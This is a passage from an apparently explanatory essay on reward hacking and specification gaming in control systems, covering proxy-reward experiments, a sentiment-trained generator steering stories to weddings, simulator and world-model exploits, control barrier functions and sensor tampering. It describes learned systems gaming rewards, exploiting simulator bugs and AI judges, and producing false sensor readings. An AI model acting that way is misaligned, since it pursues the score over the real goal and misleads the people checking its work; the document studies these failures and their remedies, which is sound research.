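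Engineers cannot measure which setting is correct, because that depends on what they want the plasma for, but they can try several and compare the results. Tracey and colleagues redesigned the reward and made other changes to training, which together improved the accuracy of the plasma's shape by up to 65 per cent in simulation. Experiments on the tokamak supported the improvement. This is ordinary engineering work, and it goes faster when engineers can measure the errors in centimetres.

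### A humanoid that walked without its feet

Robotics researchers often teach a simulated humanoid to move forward as fast as possible. The simulation usually restarts when the robot's torso drops below a certain height. This cutoff saves computing time and makes learning more stable, but it also enforces staying upright, a requirement that is implied by the word "walk" but missing from the speed measurement.

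Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which Batra and colleagues removed the cutoff. They used an algorithm that searches for many different ways of moving and classifies them by the share of time each foot spends on the ground. The researchers assumed that this share couldn't be zero for both feet, since a walking robot has to step on something. But the robot fell over at once and learned to push itself along with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air and hardly touching the ground with its feet.

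This is weaker evidence of misalignment than the tokamak case because the researchers had asked for unusual gaits and were pleased to get one. It still shows that a measurement can be exact while its designers are wrong about which behaviours it allows. A rule can also do more than its designers intended. Someone who thought the height cutoff was only a convenience, and removed it to speed up a different experiment, would have changed the goal.

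### When more capable agents did worse

Individual cases can't show how often a flawed goal causes trouble, or whether better training helps. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) made an early systematic attempt to find out in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They built nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: driving some of the cars on a busy road, giving insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, setting the level of social distancing during a COVID epidemic, and flying a plane in the video game Riverraid. They trained each agent on a proxy and then scored it on a "true" reward that represented what the designers wanted.

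They also varied how capable the agents were, mainly by changing the size of their neural networks. For each of the nine proxies, the table shows whether the true reward fell as the networks grew, and whether it fell suddenly.

| Task | Flaw in the proxy | True reward fell? | Suddenly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for changing lanes too small | Yes | Yes |
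| Traffic | Average speed in place of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Blood glucose | Health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |
| Epidemic | Too little weight on health | No | No |
| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Video game | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Video game | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |

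The clearest failure involves cars joining a highway from a side road. The designers wanted short commutes, but the proxy measured average speed, which sounds nearly the same. Agents with small networks let their cars merge, which briefly slowed the traffic behind them. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the side road and never let them merge.

Stopping one car can improve the proxy, average speed, if the others speed up enough. Suppose ten cars each average 20 metres per second when one of them merges. If that car stops instead, the other nine speed up to 25, and the average across all ten rises to 22.5, even though one driver never gets to work.

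This switch from merging to blocking happened abruptly at a certain network size, and Pan and colleagues call such sudden changes phase transitions. They matter for testing because an engineer who tried a series of slightly larger controllers would have seen steady improvement until one blocked the road. The networks were tiny by today's standards, so the sizes at which behaviour changed are only of historical interest. The more important result is that a stronger search found a loophole that a weaker one had missed, as Krakovna and colleagues had predicted.

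Comparing the proxy with the true goal beforehand would not have given much warning either. In most tasks, the proxy and true rewards were positively correlated, even in runs by agents that had learned to exploit the proxy. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad controllers by measuring how far their actions differed from those of a trusted one. Each detector did little better than guessing on at least one task.

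The more physical tasks did not do better. The true reward fell for four of the five proxies in driving and insulin dosing, one of the two in the epidemic task, and neither of the two in the game. But nine proxies are too few for a reliable comparison, especially since the researchers chose the flaws themselves.

The type of flaw is a better guide to what went wrong. Four of the proxies measured the right things but weighted them wrongly, and only one of these made the true reward fall. The other five measured something different from the real goal, or only part of it, and four of them made it fall. The tokamak's reward had this more dangerous type of flaw, because it measured the plasma but not the strain on the machine.

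The insulin task also shows that a goal can look physical but depend on what a person wants. The agent learned to reduce the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar, and larger networks reduced it further by giving more insulin. Pan and colleagues count this as misaligned because their true reward was the cost of treatment to a patient with little money. They put an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, and at those prices the safer treatment cost more. Many patients would pay for the lower risk. A glucose monitor can measure blood sugar but not how a patient weighs safety against money.

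### Stories that always ended in a wedding

A case from language modelling shows what changes when the goal is a human judgment. Dharna and colleagues retell how a team at OpenAI that included the alignment researcher Paul Christiano accidentally trained a text generator too hard on a score for positive sentiment. The score came from a second neural network that had learned from people's judgments to estimate how positive a text was.

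Descriptions of wedding parties scored extremely well, and the generator learned to produce them. Everyone who tested it used openings from fiction, and it steered every one of those stories towards a wedding. Usually the transition made some sense, but at least once the generator ended the story, inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding party.

Christiano's explanation was that the scoring network measured sentiment poorly and probably classified weddings as positive with much higher confidence than other happy events. A continuation with a wedding therefore scored highest, however the story began.

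Here the sentiment network gave a poor estimate of the one thing it was supposed to measure, whereas the tokamak's instruments gave usable values for position, current and shape, and the problem was an item missing from the list. A poor measurement is harder to fix. Removing certain coils ended the strain on the tokamak, but banning weddings would probably have made the text generator switch to the next subject the network overrated. The team would have needed a better model of what people find positive, and a stronger text generator might then have found the errors in that model too.

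On this comparison, physical goals are easier to measure and repair, but it is no easier to remember everything that belongs in them. Anyone who read a few of the stories would have noticed the wedding problem, while the strain on the tokamak was obvious only to people who knew what its coils were for.

### Limits that no reward can override

In all these cases, engineers do not have to put everything they care about into the reward. They can write a physical limit as a separate rule and block any action that would break it, however much reward the action would bring. This is harder for a text generator, because no instrument measures how misleading a sentence is.

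A penalty during training is not a rule of this kind. Degrave and colleagues penalised simulated runs that ended in a disruption, a sudden loss of control over the plasma, but they say their controllers are not guaranteed to avoid one. For tokamaks that cannot tolerate certain disruptions, they recommend a separate layer of protection, such as a simpler backup controller or an automatic cut-out.

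Control barrier functions are one way to build such a layer with a mathematical guarantee. *Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2019) begins with a function that is zero or positive when the system is in a safe state and negative when it is not. The system is safe if, once it starts in a safe state, it never leaves the safe states. To ensure this, the barrier condition limits how fast the function's value may fall. The limit tightens as the system nears the edge of the safe states, where the value may not fall at all.

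A tall water tank that overflows at 10 metres makes a simple example. It helps to express the flows as changes in depth, in metres per hour. The barrier function is the headroom, meaning 10 metres minus the current depth. Water coming in reduces the headroom and water going out increases it, so the rule is:

inflow ≤ outflow + rate × headroom

When the water is at 9.5 metres, the headroom is 0.5 metres. If the engineers choose a rate of 0.2 per hour and the outflow is 3 metres per hour, the inflow can be at most 3 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 3.1 metres per hour. The safety filter would leave a learned controller's output of 2.5 unchanged but reduce an output of 5 to 3.1.

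Even a controller that always pumps as hard as the rule allows cannot make the tank overflow. The headroom shrinks from 0.5 metres to about 0.41 after an hour and 0.18 after five hours, but it never reaches zero, because the permitted inflow falls towards the outflow as the water rises. If the equation for the tank and the gauge reading are correct, this guarantee holds whatever goal the controller has learned, even if its training went completely wrong.

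Small disturbances don't necessarily destroy the guarantee. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) gives conditions under which a disturbed system stays within a set of states slightly larger than the original set. This is a reason to set the tank's limit somewhat below the rim.

A barrier also works only if the machine always has a permitted action. The pump can always stop to prevent an overflow, but keeping the tank from running low is harder because the pump can only supply so much. If the minimum depth is 2 metres, the water is at 2.5 and the town draws 3 metres per hour, the same rule requires an inflow of at least 2.9 metres per hour. A pump that can supply only 2.5 can't comply, so the engineers need a bigger pump or a rule that starts to act earlier. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), an overview of the method, covers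 this problem of limited equipment and discusses uses in car safety systems and in robots that walk across stepping stones.

A barrier function shows that a system which starts in a given set of states will stay there, as *On the Properties of Optimal-Decay Control Barrier Functions* (2025) explains. It doesn't show that people would accept every state in that set, so whoever defines the set has to ensure that. For example, a controller that shuts the outlet valve and switches off the pump satisfies the overflow rule, because the headroom never changes, but it leaves the town without water. Engineers could add a minimum outflow as a second rule, but they would first have to recognize the need for it.

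### Cooling systems with 83 rules

Cooling large buildings is a good test of goals with limits attached. The reward can be as simple as low energy use, measured by an electricity meter. That reward is incomplete, because a chiller uses the least energy when it is off. The limits have to cover everything else people want from a cooling system.

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how DeepMind and Google gave an AI system direct control of the cooling in several Google data centres. Every five minutes, neural networks used readings from thousands of sensors to predict how possible actions would affect energy use. The system discarded actions whose effects it predicted with low confidence, as well as those that broke limits set by the operators. It sent the best remaining action to the data centre, where a local control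 system checked it against a second list of limits. Operators could take over at any time. DeepMind also kept the system within a narrow operating range, accepting smaller savings as a result.

Energy efficiency was 12 per cent better than before when the system started, and about 30 per cent better after nine months. These are the company's own figures. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that researchers criticised the company's earlier claim of a 40 per cent saving, from a version that only made recommendations, because it lacked peer review and was hard to reproduce. The same paper cites savings of 14 to 21 per cent from a different learned controller in a working data centre.

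*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) provides better documented evidence. DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane tested a related controller at two sites, a university campus and a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. For three months at each site, the learned controller and Trane's usual one ran on alternate days. The researchers compared only hours with similar weather and demand for cooling. The learned controller used about 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other, while keeping to the managers' limits about as well as the usual controller did. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) rightly describes this as two field experiments, not a broad rollout.

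The controller had to obey 59 limits on its actions and 24 on what the sensors would show afterwards. Software can check an action before sending it, so the controller never broke a limit on its actions, such as a maximum temperature setting for a chiller. Sensor readings, such as the water temperature over the next 15 minutes, depend on what happens after the action, so ten neural networks predicted the result of each of up to 100,000 possible actions. The controller rejected any action that seemed likely to break a limit, leaving a wider margin where the networks disagreed, and usually chose the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use.

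More recent work also favours blocking unsafe actions over discouraging them. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, describes a controller that first learned by imitation, after which a separate step corrected its unsafe actions. It allowed overheating far less often than controllers with penalties in their reward, and still saved substantial power. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) describes a system that replaces each unsafe action with the nearest safe one and tests controllers in a detailed simulation of the data centre before using them. Both methods start from a list of what counts as unsafe.

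Writing that list was one of the hardest parts of the commercial project. Luo and colleagues found that building managers could easily tell when something was wrong in a given situation, but could not list every possible problem in advance, which they had never needed to do. One temperature limit depended on six other numbers, some of which could change over time. The researchers also struggled to get specific figures from the managers for how bad a small violation would be, which they needed to set a penalty.

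Limits are easier to enforce on physical systems once someone has stated them, but remembering every limit is not much easier. Chatbot developers face a similar difficulty. They train on human ratings because people recognise a good answer more easily than they can define one.

Most of the mistakes that Luo and colleagues describe made the limits too strict, which is the safer kind of error. Sometimes the limits contradicted each other and left no permitted action, so the building's usual controller took over. At other times the researchers noticed that the usual controller was doing something sensible that the learned one was forbidden to do, and they relaxed the rule. People can notice when limits are too strict because the controller stops or wastes energy. When a limit is missing, the controller keeps running and its score may even improve, so people may not notice until the machine breaks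 or someone who knows it well asks why those coils are switched on.

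## Exploiting simulators and learned world models

Even with a sound reward and a complete list of limits, a controller can learn the wrong behaviour if it practises on an inaccurate copy of the machine. Simulation spares real equipment from an untrained controller and saves time. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) points out that software can run thousands of simulated robots at once, faster than real time, and can repeat an experiment exactly. It also says that no simulator is perfect, and calls the difference between the simulated and real worlds the reality gap.

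Much of the gap comes from deliberate shortcuts. Most robot simulators treat a robot's parts as perfectly rigid, although real ones bend and vibrate. They simplify contact between surfaces and rarely model the battery, so a simulated motor stays strong when a real one would weaken as the voltage dropped. Simulated people usually move in a few fixed patterns, and Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a controller could exploit wrong assumptions about people too.

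An imperfect simulator can still be useful. The tokamak controller learned entirely in simulation and then controlled a real plasma, and drones that learned largely in simulation have beaten human champions in races. A simulator's errors matter if training leads the controller into the situations where they occur.

### Why training finds a simulator's mistakes

Suppose a simulator scores 999 of 1,000 possible pumping schedules correctly and scores the other one 50 per cent too high. An engineer who checks ten schedules at random has a 99 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong. But training selects for the highest score, so the resulting controller will use the overrated schedule unless another schedule really is that good.

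*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019) describes a well-known case in which Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated playground with movable boxes, ramps and walls. The hiders earned a point when all of them were out of sight and lost one when a seeker could see any of them. The seekers' reward was the reverse. The hiders learned to barricade themselves into rooms, and the seekers learned to climb over the walls with ramps, the kind of inventiveness the researchers had hoped for.

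Some of the later strategies depended on errors in the simulated physics. Dharna and colleagues retell two examples. The hiders found that if they pushed a ramp into a corner at just the right angle, it went through the wall and out of the playground, so the seekers could not use it. The seekers learned to climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the hiders' shelter. This "box surfing" worked because the software let agents apply a force to themselves even when they were not touching the ground. *Emergent tool use*, OpenAI's post about the project, says that agents quite often exploit an environment or its physics in unintended ways.

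The seekers were rewarded for finding the hiders, and they did find them by box surfing. The mistake was in the simulated environment, which is why Dharna and colleagues put such cases in a different category from badly stated rewards. The categories overlap, though. In an early version, the environment had no edge, and the hiders learned to pick up a wall and run backwards behind it forever. The researchers fixed this by adding an outer wall to the environment and a penalty for straying too far to the reward.

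In an older case, closer to industrial control, the researcher Robert Feldt wanted software that would stop aircraft smoothly as they landed on a carrier. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, each simulated aircraft in his 1997 work hooked a cable attached to two drums, and the software controlled the pressure on the drums. Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the best-scoring programs and makes altered copies of them. Programs scored better when the forces on the aircraft, cable and pilot were lower.

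Feldt expected this to take many generations, but nearly perfect programs appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. They worked by braking with enormous force. The simulator stored the force in a fixed amount of memory, and numbers too large to fit rolled over to zero, so it sometimes recorded the most violent landings as having no force.

Feldt became suspicious because the scores were too good. That is a useful warning sign, but only for extreme exploits. If a simulator made a harmful pumping schedule look 20 per cent better than a safe one, most engineers would welcome the result without suspecting the simulator.

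After one error is fixed, an algorithm may find another to exploit. The same collection describes physicists who used an evolutionary algorithm to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The algorithm put all the atoms at a single point, which their energy formula had failed to rule out. They corrected the formula, the algorithm found a solution that broke a different physical law, and the physicists gave up on the collaboration. Fixing the errors worked for Karl Sims, whose simulated swimming creatures had gained free energy by twitching very fast, which made small calculation errors add up. After he fixed this and similar errors, the creatures evolved movements that obeyed the laws of physics.

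### Whether only simulators have bugs

These problems can persist when a controller reaches the real world, even if reality itself has no bugs. Krakovna and colleagues argue that the underlying problem is a false assumption the designers made about the environment, which the system learned to exploit, rather than the bug itself. Often the designers don't realize they made the assumption, because the detail never occurred to them. There are many ways to make the same mistake with real infrastructure. Their example is a traffic management system whose designers assume that the road network's software has no faults or security holes. A capable enough system might find one and use it.

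That example is hypothetical, but Dharna and colleagues retell a real one from 2002. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to arrange transistors on a physical circuit board into a circuit that would produce a steady signal of 25,000 cycles per second. They deliberately left out the capacitors that such a circuit normally needs. One circuit earned a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency was jumping around. It had become a radio receiver and was amplifying signals from nearby computers. The scoring software sampled the output for only two thousandths of a second, and the amplified signal looked steady over that time. The researchers had assumed that a circuit would have to generate its own signal, which was not true in their laboratory.

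Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation* reasonably argues that physical systems are still better protected than digital ones. The post is by a researcher whose team had trained a simulated running robot that learned to cartwheel. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) reports that the robot exceeded earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator. A real robot doesn't benefit from a simulator's flaws in this way. Physical processes are also far slower than electronics, so a controller has fewer chances to try things. By contrast, software that manages bank accounts or email can be trained in an environment that is practically the same as the real one, so an exploit learned in training also works in real use.

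This is partly right. When an exploit depends on a flaw that exists only in the simulator, the controller stops scoring well once it runs on the real machine. Engineers can usually tell, though it looks more like a broken controller than a misaligned one. But the controller still behaves the same way. Feldt's program would have braked a real aircraft with enormous force and injured the pilot, even though doing so would no longer have scored well. If the false assumption is about the real equipment, as it was with the radio, the score stays high and engineers get no warning from it.

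### The agent that put out fireballs

Engineers who have no good simulator can use a world model learned from recordings of the real system. The model contains mistakes that no one wrote into its code, so they are harder to find by reading it.

David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber ran into this problem in their 2018 paper *World Models*. They used a scene from the video game Doom in which the player has to dodge fireballs thrown by monsters. The score was the number of time steps the player survived, up to 2,100, or about a minute. They recorded 10,000 plays by an agent moving at random, trained a world model on them to predict what happens next, and then trained a small controller entirely inside the world model.

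In early experiments, the controller found a way to move that stopped the monsters from firing during some plays. If a fireball began to form anyway, the controller moved in a way that made it vanish. Neither trick works in the real game. The controller could read the world model's internal state as well as its predictions, which made it easier to find movements that made the predictions wrong. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a policy usually works by reaching situations unlike any in the recordings, where the world model is wrong.

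To remedy this, they made the world model less predictable. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness goes into each prediction. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested them in the real game.

| Temperature | Average score inside the world model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
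| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

An agent that moved at random averaged 210 in the real game, slightly more than the two controllers with the best scores inside the world model. Exploitation explains only part of this poor performance. At a temperature of 0.10, the simulated monsters never fired whatever the agent did, so the controller had nothing to learn from. At higher temperatures, tricks for exploiting the model became unreliable and dodging became worthwhile. With too much randomness, the simulated game was too hard to learn well.

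Ha and Schmidhuber could not tell from the scores inside the world model that 1.15 was the best setting. They had to play the real game to find out, and the equivalent test on a power station would be much more expensive.

World models have improved a lot since then, but the same kind of error still occurs in robotics. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a robot arm had to pick up a cube, and one of the world models predicted that the cube would attach to the arm even when the gripper missed it. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar false grasp and gives two reasons why such errors grow. A world model that predicts a long sequence builds each prediction on its earlier ones, so small errors accumulate. And as the controller learns, it starts to act in ways that the original recordings didn't cover.

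### Videos that hid their mistakes

A world model can also exploit flaws in whatever scores it. Many recent world models for robotics produce video of a robot carrying out an instruction, and developers train them further by rewarding good videos. *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used two general-purpose AI judges of video quality for this training and found four ways in which bad videos scored higher than they should have.

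In some videos, blur, shadows or an object in the foreground hid physical mistakes. One of these scored 0.79 out of 1 for visual quality. Others showed hardly any movement, which left few chances for physical mistakes, and one of these scored 2.76 out of 5 for following its instruction. Some had very plain backgrounds, and one of these scored 0.80 for visual quality. Others appeared to follow the instruction but broke physical laws, and one of these still scored 3 out of 5 for physics.

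Some of these scores are mediocre, and Li and colleagues say that the rewards mostly stayed within a narrow range during training. The evidence therefore shows blind spots in the judges more clearly than it shows a world model getting steadily better at exploiting them. It is still relevant to the case for leaving people out of AI systems, because one of the judges had learned from human feedback about videos. The scoring therefore brought a stand-in for human approval into a physics prediction task.

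Li and colleagues responded with a stricter AI judge. It first describes what is visible in a video without being given the instruction, so the instruction is less likely to bias the description. It then checks the description against a fixed list of requirements and gives no credit if the task failed or something essential is hidden.

### When a world model ranks two policies wrongly

The fireball agent shows that an agent can exploit a world model, but not how accurate the model must be to prevent this. A small example with a pump makes that question precise.

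Suppose a controller can pump steadily, which earns a reward of 1 per day, or pump hard, which earns 1.2 per day until a pipe bursts and nothing afterwards. A discount of 0.95 means that each day counts 5 per cent less than the day before. Steady pumping is then worth:

1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.95) = 20

If the recordings contain no burst pipes, the world model may predict that pipes never burst. It then values hard pumping at 1.2 × 20 = 24, and the controller chooses it. If the real chance of a burst is p per day, the true value is:

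1.2 / (1 − 0.95 × (1 − p))

When p is 5 per cent, the true value of hard pumping is about 12.3, much less than that of steady pumping. Hard pumping is the better policy only when p is below about 1.05 per cent. The world model is wrong about bursts in either case, but its error leads to the worse policy only above that threshold. Just above it, the model is still right on almost 99 days out of 100.

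*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) builds a general theory on this kind of reversal. It calls a world model exploitable if one policy does better than another in the model but worse in reality. Only the order of the policies counts, so a world model can make large errors without being exploitable, and small errors can matter a great deal if they reverse the order.

The definition adapts one that Skalse and colleagues gave for reward hacking, in which the world is the same but the rewards differ. They call a proxy reward hackable if one policy scores higher than another under the proxy but lower under the true reward. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to its owner. A reward for cleaning only the attic and bedroom is incomplete but safe, because earning more of it never leaves the owner worse off. A reward for cleaning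 only the attic is hackable, because the robot earns more by cleaning the attic than by cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer to have those two cleaned.

Exploiting a faulty world model is closely related to exploiting a faulty reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that for any pair of policies that a faulty world model ranks wrongly, there is also a faulty reward that would rank them wrongly in the real world. The reverse isn't always true. For example, if a reward depends only on which button the controller presses, the world model's mistakes about what happens next can't change the ranking.

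### Why exploitation is hard to rule out

A controller could pump hard at random on 10 per cent of days, rather than every day or never. The world model's estimate of this policy's value is 20.4, but its true value is about 18.6 if the burst risk is 5 per cent. Real controllers have many such adjustable settings, which together define a continuous range of policies.

Each policy is like a point on a map with two sets of contour lines, one for its value in the world model and one for its value in reality. At most points, the steepest way up differs at least slightly between the two. Wherever it does, some small step goes up on one set of contours and down on the other, so the world model ranks the policies at either end of that step in the wrong order. The only way to avoid this is for the two uphill directions to match at every point, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that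 the world model must then rank all policies exactly as reality does. Any other world model is exploitable, unless either it or reality rates every policy equally. Skalse and colleagues had already proved the corresponding result for rewards.

The theorem still holds even if the controller chooses only among policies that are close to the best, or only among those that rarely act at random.

The result proves that a wrongly ranked pair exists, but not that training will find it or that the mistake will do much harm. If the two uphill directions are nearly the same, a step that goes up on one map and down on the other is almost level on both, so the mistake does little harm. The proof also assumes a finite number of situations and actions, whereas the depth of water in a tank varies continuously.

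Engineers might try to escape the theorem by limiting the controller to a short list of approved policies. This offers some reassurance for rewards, because Skalse and colleagues proved that almost any finite list has a proxy reward that ranks the policies either more finely or less finely than the true reward but never reverses their order. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that there is no such general guarantee for world models. Its counterexample is harmless, since it uses three policies that every possible world model ranks correctly, which means no model's ranking can differ from the true one, safely or otherwise. The pump example illustrates the danger better, because its list contains only two policies and the world model still ranks the wrong one higher.

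### How far ahead it is safe to plan

Since exploitation is so hard to rule out entirely, the paper also asks when it must be small. It ignores a disagreement unless the world model and reality each prefer their own choice by more than some tolerance, ε. The world model's error, δ, is the most by which it can misjudge the probability of what happens next, which is 0.05 for the pump. The planning horizon is 1 / (1 − discount), or 20 days in the example. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no disagreement can exceed the tolerance as long as the horizon is at most:

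H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

With a tolerance of 1, the most the controller can earn in a day, this simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. An error of 5 per cent then allows a horizon of about 5.5 days, and an error of 1 per cent allows 11 days. To plan over the full 20 days, the error must be below about 0.28 per cent. As a rough rule, planning ten times further ahead requires a world model a hundred times more accurate.

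This is a worst-case guarantee, and the actual disagreement is often much smaller. In one of the paper's examples, the formula allows a disagreement of up to 8.79, but the actual disagreement is 0.66.

The formula also has a drawback for use on real equipment, because it measures real outcomes over the same short horizon as the world model. If engineers shorten the pump controller's horizon to 5.5 days, it still chooses hard pumping. Over that horizon, the loss from this choice is only about 0.1, because most of the consequences of a burst pipe come too late to count. But the town still has to deal with them, and over the original 20-day horizon the loss is 7.7.

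### Which remedies work

A common remedy is to train the controller in many versions of a simulator, each with different values for properties such as friction and weight. An exploit that depends on one exact value then fails in most of them. If half the pump simulators had a 5 per cent burst risk and half had none, hard pumping would be worth about 18.2 on average, and training would correctly favour steady pumping. But this works only if somebody thought to vary the burst risk, and varying only the demand for water would not help, however many times it was done.

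Another is to train several world models and distrust any prediction on which they differ, as the commercial cooling controller did with its ten networks. This can catch errors where data is scarce. It helps less when all the models learned from the same recordings and none of those include burst pipes, because the models may all make the same wrong prediction. Ha and Schmidhuber similarly thought that uncertainty estimates reduced the problem without solving it.

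Shorter planning has some experimental support. *Dream-MPC* (2026) describes a planner that looks only a short way ahead and replans at every step. On one simulated balancing task, the planner's predicted rewards were close to its actual rewards, which suggests that it wasn't exploiting its world model. However, the test covered only thirty runs.

Jiang and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They start many practice runs near the difficult moments, such as just before a grasp, rather than predicting a whole task from the beginning, so errors have less time to build up. They also update the world model with new recordings as the policy changes. For robot policies that began with very few demonstrations, average success on a standard set of simulated tasks rose from 40.5 to 69.5 per cent. An earlier method that trained in a world model without these precautions reached 50.9 per cent and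 made no progress on the longest tasks. Jiang and colleagues also used a better world model, so the precautions may not explain the whole difference. A follow-up, *WoVR+* (2026), extends the approach to longer tasks and several camera views.

Other results are more modest. *DexWAC* (2026) trained policies for robot hands in a world model trained on only 50 recordings per task, and average success rose from 65.5 to 67.75 per cent. The researchers suspect that longer training increasingly exploited errors in the predicted contacts. The problem was worst when the system generated many proposals and kept the one with the highest predicted score, the method most likely to select an overrated proposal. *HaWMPO* (2026) instead reduces the reward for stretches of video that look badly wrong. This helps as long as something can recognise those stretches.

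Almost all of these methods eventually depend on trials outside the world model. In the cube experiments, the researchers ran the trained planner, recorded its failures and used them to correct the world model. The success rate on the harder tasks rose from 66.6 to 84.8 per cent with one world model and from 83.4 to 88.6 per cent with another. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* adds that nobody can yet predict when the exploitation will return. *PlayWorld* (2026) describes robot policies that drifted during training into actions that made no sense in reality but scored well in the world model. It recommends using real trials to decide when to stop training, because the predicted score can keep rising while real success falls.

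Trials can also test the world model itself. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, warns that a simulator can look convincing and still rank policies wrongly. It describes a test that runs several versions of a policy on a real robot and checks whether the simulator ranks them in the same order. This applies the formal definition of exploitation to a sample of policies. For a harder test, the survey suggests training a policy to exploit the simulator and seeing what flaws this exposes.

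Physical systems have an advantage here because the result of a trial on a real machine doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But a trial reveals frequent failures much more easily than rare ones. If the pipe's real burst risk were 2 per cent per day, hard pumping would be worth about 17.4, still clearly worse than steady pumping. A 30-day trial would have a 55 per cent chance of ending without a burst, and hard pumping would then have looked 20 per cent better every day. Engineers who understand pipes would measure the pressure on the first day and compare it with what the pipe can bear, rather than wait for a burst. This works as long as the pressure gauge is right.

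## False readings from sensors

Flattery can sway the feedback a person gives an AI system, but it has no effect on whether a pipe bursts. Feedback from a physical system can still be wrong because a controller receives only sensor readings, such as a voltage from a pressure gauge or an image from a camera, and its reward depends on those readings.

Measurement tampering by the system itself and sensor spoofing by an outsider can produce the same false reading, but only tampering is a form of misalignment. Suppose a gauge shows 4 metres of water in a tank that contains only 1 metre. A controller that has learned to produce this reading with well-timed bursts of pumping is misaligned, because it competently pursues a high reading instead of a full tank. If a saboteur has rewired the gauge, the controller may be pursuing what its designers intended, but with wrong information. A better reward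 could end the bursts of pumping and a lock on the gauge would stop the saboteur, but neither would solve the other problem. Safety limits that rely on the gauge fail in both cases.

### The evolved radio

A system that learns entirely on real equipment can still produce the right sensor readings without doing its job. The circuit that picked up radio signals from nearby computers, instead of generating its own signal as intended, did so on a real circuit board. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell explain how the scoring made this possible.

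The board connected ten transistors through programmable switches, and an evolutionary algorithm chose the switch settings. An instrument converted the frequency of each circuit's output into a voltage, which a computer read 20 times, a ten-thousandth of a second apart. One part of the score rewarded a strong output, even if it was only noise, because early attempts that rewarded only proper oscillation had failed to get started. The other part rewarded closeness to the target of 25,000 cycles per second, multiplied by the lowest of the 20 frequencies divided by the highest. A circuit whose frequency ranged from 20,000 to 25,000 kept only 80 per cent of that part. The multiplication took almost nothing off the score for a radio signal that held steady through all 20 readings.

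In 10 of the 20 runs, the algorithm produced a circuit that actually oscillated, within 1 per cent of the target. The radio circuits used the board's metal tracks as an aerial, though nobody had thought of the tracks as a component.

Some circuits from related experiments depended on nearby equipment. Several worked only while an oscilloscope was measuring them, because they used it as a path to ground. An engineer who checked one of these with the oscilloscope would have found it working, even though it would fail once the oscilloscope was disconnected. Other circuits stopped oscillating when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

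It is debatable whether the radio counts as measurement tampering. The circuit produced a signal that the instrument could not distinguish from success in the time available, but it never altered the instrument, so this could also be called ordinary specification gaming. Either way, the case shows the practical value of a separate check. The oscilloscope exposed the radio because it measured the output for longer and was not used to choose the circuits.

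A simulation would probably not have revealed the loophole in advance. Bird and Layzell point out that experimenters simulate only the parts of the environment they consider relevant, and nobody would have included radio waves from the office computers.

### The hand in front of the camera

The simulated hand that hovered between a camera and an object fooled the person viewing the image, who was in effect the sensor. The camera worked correctly, but a flat picture contains little information about distance, so from one angle a hand in front of an object can look like a hand around it. Training could find that position without the system learning any model of human eyesight.

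This case falls between the two kinds of task that people usually contrast. The reward was a human judgment about a physical fact, so engineers could replace it with a better measurement. A second camera at the side would have shown the gap, and sensors in the fingertips would have detected no contact. There is no equivalent measurement of whether a chatbot's answer was helpful.

### Robots whose faulty sensors paid a bonus

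*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) studies the problem by giving simulated robots sensor faults that the robots can exploit.

One robot had four legs and was rewarded for running forward. Real legged robots often estimate their speed with an inertial sensor, which can report too high a speed when hard footfalls overload it. The researchers imitated this fault by giving the robot a bonus whenever its contact force exceeded 400 and its speed exceeded 3.5, in the simulator's units. The bonus was ten times the force, so it was always more than 4,000 points. Another robot, a simulated cheetah, received a bonus for running fast with its front end close to the ground. This imitated a downward-facing optical sensor, which overestimates speed when it is too near the surface.

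In a third task, a robot arm had to reach a target. The arm received a one-time bonus of 50 for keeping its tip inside a small region for 15 consecutive steps, as if it were holding down a hidden button that changed its reward.

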